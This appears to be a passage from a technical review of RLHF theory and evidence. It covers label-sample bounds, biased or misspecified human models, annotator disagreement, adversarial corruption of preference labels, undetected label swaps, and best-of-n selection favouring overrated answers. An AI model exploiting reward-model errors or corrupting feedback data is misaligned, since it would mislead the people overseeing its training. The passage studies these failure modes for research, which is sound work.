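Gaikwad's abstract attributes the exponential difficulty to not knowing where to look. Suppose the labels can distinguish the two worlds, as with A and C, but only in a region the learner doesn't know. Outside that region, the two answers are equally good and the labels are coin tosses. The learner has a list of N candidate regions, each covering 5% of inputs and containing m labels.

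For each candidate, the learner counts the labels for each answer, and it then trusts the candidate with the most lopsided count. It goes wrong only if some candidate happens to lean strongly the wrong way. By a standard bound on random sums, the chance of this is at most exp(−g²m) for each candidate, and therefore at most N · exp(−g²m) overall. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the learner needs

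m = log(N/δ)/g²,

and 20 times as many labels in total. The table uses g = 0.1 and δ = 1%.

| What the learner knows about the region | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|
| exact location | 4,605 |
| one of 20 candidates | 15,200 |
| one of 1,000 candidates | 23,000 |
| one of a million candidates | 36,800 |
| only that it covers 5% of inputs | 92,100 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the number of labels required by 60%. In the last row, the learner ignores the region and counts all labels together. The overall margin is then αg, or half a percentage point, so the number of labels is of order 1/(αg)² instead of 1/(αg²). If the region is a random scatter of inputs that never repeat, this order is also necessary, and the two-point bound requires about 16,100 labels at the same accuracy. Complete ignorance of the region therefore multiplies the number of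 labels by a factor of order 1/α, which is far from exponential.

The total stays low because the same answer is better throughout the region and mistakes elsewhere don't count toward the error. Now suppose people's preferences matter on all 100 prompt types, and labels lean the other way on some of them. If exactly one type is unusual, log N is 4.6. If any five may be, it is 18, and if any subset may be, it is 69. In the last case, labels on one type provide no information about another, so the learner must again treat each type as a separate question and needs at least 1,985 labels for an average error of 5%.

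This is one way in which learning can require exponentially many labels. If 20 yes-or-no features describe each prompt, there are about a million kinds of prompt. If the exceptions can be any subset of these kinds, the same Assouad bound gives a minimum of nearly 21 million labels, and each further feature doubles this number. The growth is exponential in the number of features, not in the rarity or subtlety of the bias, and it disappears if a short rule describes the exceptions. If labellers' errors can be described as compactly as Yudkowsky says, few labels are needed to find the pattern, though the computation may still be hard.

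Finding a region where labels behave unusually doesn't show that they are wrong there. Suppose labels favour the shorter answer on 95 types and the longer one on five. People may want short answers everywhere but be misled by something about the five types, or they may want long answers there. A learner that assumes one preference for all types treats the five as errors, while a learner with a separate parameter for each type treats them as real preferences. Both interpretations fit the same labels, and more data won't settle which is right.

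### Bias that keeps the order

Some systematic biases change how large a reward difference looks without reversing it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, note that if a bias makes a worse answer look better on average, the best answer can't be identified. They consider this unrealistic and assume instead that the perceived reward is an increasing function h of the true reward. Their biased Bradley-Terry model is

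P(a preferred to b) = exp(h(r(a))) / (exp(h(r(a))) + exp(h(r(b)))).

Under this assumption, a majority vote on each pair is eventually right, but the bias changes how many labels that takes. In their example, h(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1. Answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 then look only 0.03 apart, and distinguishing them takes about 11 times as many labels as it would without bias. Answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 look 0.17 apart, and distinguishing them takes about a third as many labels as it would without bias.

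The slowdown is greatest for answers with rewards near zero. Ji and colleagues show that a standard cautious algorithm, which works from biased ratings instead of comparisons, has a loss that can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4). The two-point method gives the same rate for every learner that uses preference labels under this bias. Let one answer have reward x and the other 0, so that the perceived difference is x². The average loss in one of the two worlds is at least (x/4) · exp(−nx⁴/2), and the best choice of x gives

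lost reward ≥ 0.16/n^(1/4).

With 10,000 labels the loss is 0.016, compared with 0.0015 without bias. Halving it takes 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many. The loss still goes to zero as the number of labels grows, and there is no error floor for choosing the better answer.

If the learner doesn't know h, no number of labels is enough to recover the true rewards, because true rewards r with bias h produce the same labels as true rewards h(r) without bias. The learner can rank the answers to each prompt but can't tell how much better one answer is than another, which matters if improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. A linear reward class may also not contain h(r), and its best fit can then put some answers in the wrong order.

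The assumption excludes the tax example. Because h depends only on the true reward, two equally good answers must look equally good to labellers, whatever their tone. This is often false for answers that labellers can't check.

Ji and colleagues also compare ratings with preference labels when the same bias affects both. In a problem with two answers, ratings need fewer samples whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4. The advantage of preference labels in their theory therefore comes from assuming that preference labels are less biased than ratings. They consider this assumption reasonable because preference-based methods work well in practice, although that success could have other causes.

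### Slightly wrong models of people

A learner could try to correct for bias with a better model of how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how accurate such a model has to be. They consider learning from demonstrations, where the learner infers people's goals from their actions, but the same question arises for preference labels.

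Hong and colleagues prove that a tiny modelling error can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. For a narrow range of reward parameters, the person is strongly drawn to a tiny interval around one particular number, but the learner's model leaves this out. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the attraction affects only about one choice in a thousand, and the KL divergence between the person and the model is about 0.02. But if the dataset contains exactly that number, the learner's inference is very different from the correct one. They note that this construction is adversarial and that such a dataset would not be typical of the person.

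The trick doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, because a label has only two possible values, which leave no room for a tiny interval. A KL divergence of 0.02 can change a label's probability by at most ten percentage points, but that is enough to turn 55% into 45% and reverse the order of two nearly tied answers.

The more hopeful result of Hong and colleagues assumes that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downward in the reward parameters with strength at least c. Then, on average over datasets,

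squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · KL(person ‖ model),

where the divergence is averaged over the situations that the person encounters. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers a guaranteed limit on the error.

For Bradley-Terry labels, c depends on how decisive the choices are. Suppose the only parameter is the reward difference between two answers. Then c is about 0.2 if the difference is at most 1 and about 0.0066 if it can be as large as 5, so the factor 2/c is about 10 or 300, respectively. With several parameters, one comparison provides information about only one combination of them, so the assumption fails for individual labels. A similar argument would need curvature on average over the dataset, which again depends on coverage.

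The theorem still holds when labels are systematically reversed, but it then guarantees little. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the labels are reversed, and the learner assumes they are not. The learner infers a difference of −1, a squared error of 4. The divergence is 0.46 and the bound on the squared error is 4.7, so the theorem allows an inference that gets the order wrong.

If the labels are reversed on a tenth of the inputs and one parameter governs all inputs, the average divergence is 0.046 and the bound is 0.47. The learner infers a difference of 0.78, so its squared error is 0.05 and it gets the order right. But if the biased tenth has its own parameter, the learner still infers −1 on those inputs, so a small average divergence doesn't guarantee a small error on the biased inputs.

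Hong and colleagues tested their upper bound on simulated biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and on a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the true human behaviour. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play toward this behaviour, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position, the single unknown number in the reward, improved steadily. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward can be identified if the learner has the correct model of the person. For the tax labels, two different models of the labellers fit equally well, so the learner can't choose the correct one from the labels alone, and the two models lead to opposite rewards.

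## How well the common assumptions fit human labels

Most of the bounds so far assume one true reward, a known link function and errors that are independent across labels. They describe the worst instance in a class, sometimes with an adversary who knows everything, and a learner that has only the labels. Human labels violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations make learning harder than the bounds imply, and others make it much easier.

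### One reward for everyone

If people want different things, a natural target is the answer with the highest average reward, but most labels can favour a different one. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer a by 2, 40% prefer answer b by 5, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. Answer b is better on average by 0.8, but 53% of labels favour a, because a strong preference still counts as only one label. The labels would split the same way if everybody preferred a by 0.12. A learner that can't tell these two cases apart loses at least 0.11 reward on average in one of them, however many labels it has. Dropping the assumption of a single shared reward can therefore create an error floor.

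*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures this problem by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a training method delivers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues write in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their rewards. Their finer analysis covers RLHF with clipped rewards, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the paper's subtitle.

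There may be no best answer, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three labellers rank three answers as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. In this example, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on pairs that split 67 to 33.

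A single person's choices may also form cycles, for example when different qualities decide different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models for this and found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every combination of model and dataset. Shah and colleagues' flexible models rely on that condition. The result matters when AI judges supply the labels, but it isn't evidence about people.

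*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how often people disagree, using two datasets. In MultiPref, which has four labels on each of 10,000 pairs, labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five labels on each of 12,000 pairs, they disagreed on 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

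Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of each sample, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%, respectively. The sorting required judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately.

The link function is probably the less serious half of this assumption. Suppose people follow Thurstone's model and three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Labels favour the best answer over the middle one 84.1% of the time, and the middle over the worst equally often. A learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to these labels predicts that the best beats the worst 96.6% of the time. The true figure is 97.7%, but the learner still ranks the answers correctly. Instead of changing the model to fit people,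 Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran human studies on whether people can be led to express preferences that fit the assumed model more closely.

### Do the labels record preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that people often answer without having any preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged that 57% reflected no real attitude. They picked these cases because the ratings differed, so the 57% doesn't measure how common such labels are.

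When a labeler has no preference, the label is random, with either answer equally likely. If a fifth of all labels are like this and they are spread evenly across inputs, they have the same effect as a flip rate of 0.1, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels. On a pair where nobody has a preference, picking either answer loses nothing. These labels therefore slow learning without creating an error floor, unless they are concentrated on particular inputs.

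In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters from this data flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, the majority changes on 17 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the raters is kept, and on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half is kept. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be the sum of both comparisons, although only the first removes inconsistent raters.

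The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. That figure is the difference between the two halves' mean ratings, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels. The simulated panels had only five raters each, and on a prompt that 55% of people call harmful, a panel of five reaches the opposite verdict 41% of the time. Repeating the draws averages out some of this noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with removing half of the raters at random. They also measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. A careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones can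 therefore look inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues' correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating is more informative. It suggests that raters differ systematically, so more labels wouldn't average out the differences. But it doesn't show which raters are right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### What agreement between labellers measures

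In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer for 51 pairs (68%). They did so for 74% of the pairs on which they had first reported a strong preference and 59% of those with a slight preference, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", so at most 32% of the preferences were reversed.

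It is tempting to turn such a figure into a flip rate. If a person always has a definite preference and each label is wrong independently with probability η, two labels agree with probability

(1 − η)² + η².

This equals 0.68 at η = 0.2. But very different worlds give the same agreement.

| What produces the labels | Agreement on repeats | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A definite preference, with random flips | 68% | 0.2 |
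| Bradley-Terry with a reward difference of 1.39 | 68% | 0 |
| Definite preferences on 36% of pairs, coin tosses on the rest | 68% | 0 on the 36%, undefined elsewhere |
| A cue that leads people to the worse answer 80% of the time | 68% | 0.8 |

Agreement measures how consistent labels are, but not whether they are correct. If a misleading cue fooled labelers every time, agreement would be perfect and every label would be wrong.

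Agreement between people depends heavily on the task. It was nearly 80% on 300 pairs of answers in *TaP* (2025). In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other just 10% of the time because most disagreements involved a tie. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 model answers had an average correlation of 0.967.

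People can also be consistent with themselves but not with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Independent flips would reduce both self-consistency and agreement between annotators, so this pattern suggests that annotators applied different standards.

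Shared mistakes violate independence in a more harmful way. If the errors of any two labellers on a pair have correlation c, then m labels are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. At c = 0.1, a hundred labels are worth about nine, and no number of labels is worth more than ten. Asking more people about the same pair soon stops helping, though asking about other pairs may still help if the shared mistakes vary from one pair to the next.

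### Flips that depend on the input

A flip rate that varies between pairs is harmless in the long run if it depends only on the pair and stays below one half. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) credit this result to Menon and colleagues.

The result no longer holds if the flip rate also depends on which answer the person favoured. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer, but one in five of them chooses the long one because it looks more thorough, and nobody switches the other way. Only 48% of labels then favour the short answer, so flipping 12% of the labels has reversed the majority. If the flip rate were 12% for everyone, the short answer would still lead with 57.6%.

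Im and Grigas prove that flips of this kind leave every learner with a worst-case error proportional to the average flip rate. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, separate the part of the error that more labels remove from the part they don't. Let α be the share of inputs where labels may be uninformative or mostly wrong, and suppose that elsewhere the labels keep more than a fraction w of the true margin. For a choice between two options, the worst-case excess error is at least

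α/2 + constant × (1/w) · √(1/n).

With α = 5%, every learner has a floor of 2.5%. The argument resembles the one for worlds A and B under Gaikwad's label model, because the learner can't tell from the labels which way to decide on the affected inputs. Zhu and colleagues also show that minimising disagreement with the recorded labels has a floor of at most α, if the hypothesis class contains the rule that best fits the noisy labels. Knowing more about the noise can therefore at most halve the worst-case floor, unless the learner also gets better labels or stronger assumptions.

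*When Human Preferences Flip* makes a stronger assumption, that each pair's flip probability can be estimated from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the model's own estimate of their rewards. Its guarantee requires an accurate estimate of that probability. The labels on a pair can't provide one by themselves, so the guarantee depends on the assumed link between flips and these features. If the assumption is wrong, the correction may reverse good labels.

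### Hard instances and real tasks

An instance-dependent bound applies to the particular instance at hand, unlike a minimax bound, which covers the worst case over all instances. Suppose a learner compares two answers without knowing the margin between them and stops asking for labels once it is confident. It must be right at least 95% of the time, whatever the margin. The minimax number of labels is infinite because the margin may be arbitrarily small.

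For a world with margin g, the nearest world with a different best answer is one where labels split almost evenly. The learner must choose the first world's best answer at least 95% of the time in that world and at most 5% of the time in the other. This requires a total KL divergence of at least 0.9 · log(19), or about 2.65, so the average number of labels is at least 2.65 divided by the divergence per label.

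| Margin g | KL per label | Labels required on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.368 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0201 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | about 13,200 |

The two-point bound on lost reward is pessimistic for a related reason. Its hardest case has a reward difference of 1/√n, which shrinks as labels accumulate, but the differences in a real task don't change. Suppose reward differences are spread evenly between 0 and 2 across prompts, with m labels on each prompt. A majority vote then loses about 1/(2m) per prompt on average. With 100 labels per prompt, this loss is 0.005, a third of the worst-case lower bound of 0.015. With 10,000, it is a thirtieth of the bound for that many labels.

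Close comparisons are common in practice, though. For each participant, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the 15 pairs out of 100 whose answers differed most because of the participant's stored memories. Of the 821 judgements it kept, 148 were still ties, 382 were slight preferences, and 291 were strong preferences. As training improves a model, its answers probably become more alike in quality, which would bring new comparisons closer to the constructed instances.

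Under Bradley-Terry, an even split in the labels means that either choice does little harm, but this is less certain for real labels. Zhang and colleagues found significant preferences in both directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The labels on such a pair may be evenly split although many people lose a lot from either choice.

The floor from mostly wrong labels depends only on whether the task has inputs where most labels are wrong, so it doesn't require a carefully chosen instance either. Whether a task has such inputs is an empirical question that can't be determined from agreement rates.

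### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones

An adversary who knows the data and the learner can place every false label where it does the most damage. Ordinary mistakes are usually less well placed. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, fit the rewards together with a separate correction for each label, and penalise the corrections so that most are zero. If k of the n labels have arbitrary errors of limited size, the squared error on the compared pairs is at most of order

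(d + k)/n.

With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 labels, up to about 1,000 bad labels leave the order of this guarantee unchanged. The error goes to zero as long as k grows more slowly than n. If k is a fixed share ε of n, a squared error of order ε remains, so the error itself is of order √ε, as in the results on corrupted datasets.

Bukharin and colleagues also simulated different kinds of labeling mistakes on robot control tasks, scoring the result relative to training on the true reward. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the standard method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 as they made labels more random, which mainly affects close pairs. When they instead reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.09 as the number of reversals increased, and their robust method reached only 0.21. The comparison is rough because the two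 kinds of noise didn't involve equal numbers of wrong labels.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found the opposite for text by training reward models on a public set of human preferences with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the pairs with the smallest estimated reward differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest left it mostly intact. The most damaging errors thus seem to depend on the data and the learner, which is a reason to doubt that a real attacker could place them perfectly without access to both.

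Ordinary mistakes can also be as concentrated as an adversary's, for example if they all fall on prompts where the worse answer sounds more confident. Labelers' improvement with practice may not help, because errors that shrink over time can still keep regret high if they are consistently biased in one direction.

None of these studies measures how often people mislabel on purpose. But Wu shows that someone who altered recorded labels might easily escape notice. Fifty people chose between two AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. They couldn't see the two answers side by side at that point, which made the swap harder to spot. Even so, asking labellers to explain their recorded choices seems a poor safeguard against tampering.

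### What else a learner may know

The lower bounds assume the learner has only the labels, but datasets can contain more information. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer answer a by 2 and 40% prefer b by 5. From single anonymous labels, a learner can't distinguish this from a world where everyone slightly prefers a. If each person labels the pair twice, without remembering the first label, the two labels agree 87% of the time in the divided world and 50% in the other, so about twenty people are enough to tell the worlds apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise labels alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. Knowing which labels came from the same person is another way to identify these types.

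People's past labels are much more informative than their demographics. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Zhang and colleagues kept every individual label instead of the majority verdict, and trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards. This improved the detection of divisive pairs by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

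Trusted labels can remove an error floor altogether, as the lawyer's labels did in the tax example. The experts don't have to be as accurate as that lawyer. Ordinary labels have a KL divergence of 0 between worlds A and B, but if each expert picks the better answer 80% of the time, each of their labels has a divergence of

0.6 · log(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

A majority vote chooses the wrong world 3.3% of the time with seven of these labels and 0.4% with fifteen.

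The figure of 80% is cautious. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), trained experts who rated emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 on one factor and 0.69 on another, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For a balanced yes-or-no judgement with independent errors, a kappa of 0.69 would mean each expert is wrong 8.5% of the time. The lower end of its confidence interval, 0.39, would mean an error rate of 19%. These conversions are rough because the experts gave graded ratings. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

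These numbers apply when only one cue might mislead people. If any of 20 cues might mislead them, 19 trusted labels per cue (380 in total) keep the chance of any wrong conclusion below 5%.

Pretrained models help by reducing the number of parameters that have to be estimated from the labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to propose and score about 12 features of each pair, then fitted one weight per feature to the 291 strong preferences. A worst-case rate of √(V/n) would allow an excess error of order 0.2, but the fitted model predicted the choices of new people correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly.

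The repeated judgements suggest how much prediction could still improve. People repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time. If all strong preferences are equally stable, a perfect predictor would be right 85% of the time. If some never change and the rest are random, it would be right 74% of the time. This range is based on 46 repeated pairs, and the upper end could be higher if some people switched to a tie.

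### When training selects for high reward

Engineers have good reason to find the worst-case bounds too pessimistic. The constants are loose, real tasks are rarely as hard as the constructed instances, and pretrained models already contain much of the information that labels would otherwise have to provide. Models trained on human preferences also work well in practice, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Random flips do roughly what the simple theory predicts. The theory multiplies the margin by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate, so flipping 25% of labels should halve it. Wu found that the average reward difference halved at a flip rate of 16% in a smaller model and 33% in a larger one. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

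But accuracy on ordinary pairs can be a poor guide to what happens after training, because training toward high reward favours the answers whose rewards are most overestimated, even when no adversary is involved. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a language model's answers accurately but mistakenly gives the other 1% a very high score. If the system generates 64 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, it returns an overrated answer 47% of the time. With 500 answers, it does so 99% of the time.

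Wu tested selection of this kind on 200 prompts, with up to 64 answers each. With half of the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. This was unavoidable because such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so anyone tracking only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The corrupted model also favoured longer answers more strongly than the original model did. Because the original model was trained on human labels too, the test can't detect mistakes in those labels.

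The charge of pessimism therefore holds for estimates of how many ordinary labels to buy, but not for error floors. An average error floor of 1% can lead to failures on nearly half of all prompts once the system selects for high reward. This also affects where to use trusted labels. In the example with 64 answers, an expert will find about one flawed answer among 100 random answers, but about 47 among 100 selected ones.
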